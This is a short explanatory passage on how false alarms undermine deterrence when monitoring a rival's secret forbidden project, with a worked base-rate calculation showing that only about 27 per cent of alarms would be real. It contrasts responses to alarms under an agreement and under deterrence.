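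False alarms are a serious problem for deterrence. Suppose that in any year there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival secretly starts a forbidden project. Monitoring detects 90 per cent of such projects, but it also raises an alarm in 5 per cent of years without one. In a given year, the probability of an alarm caused by a real project is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, and the probability of a false alarm is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. Only 27 per cent of alarms would be real, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that had not started a project.

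The same monitoring might be good enough for an agreement, because the first response to an alarm could be a question or an inspection. If inspectors found nothing, both sides could keep to the agreement. A government that relies on deterrence needs much stronger evidence before it acts, and has to get it from a rival that has strong reasons to hide it.
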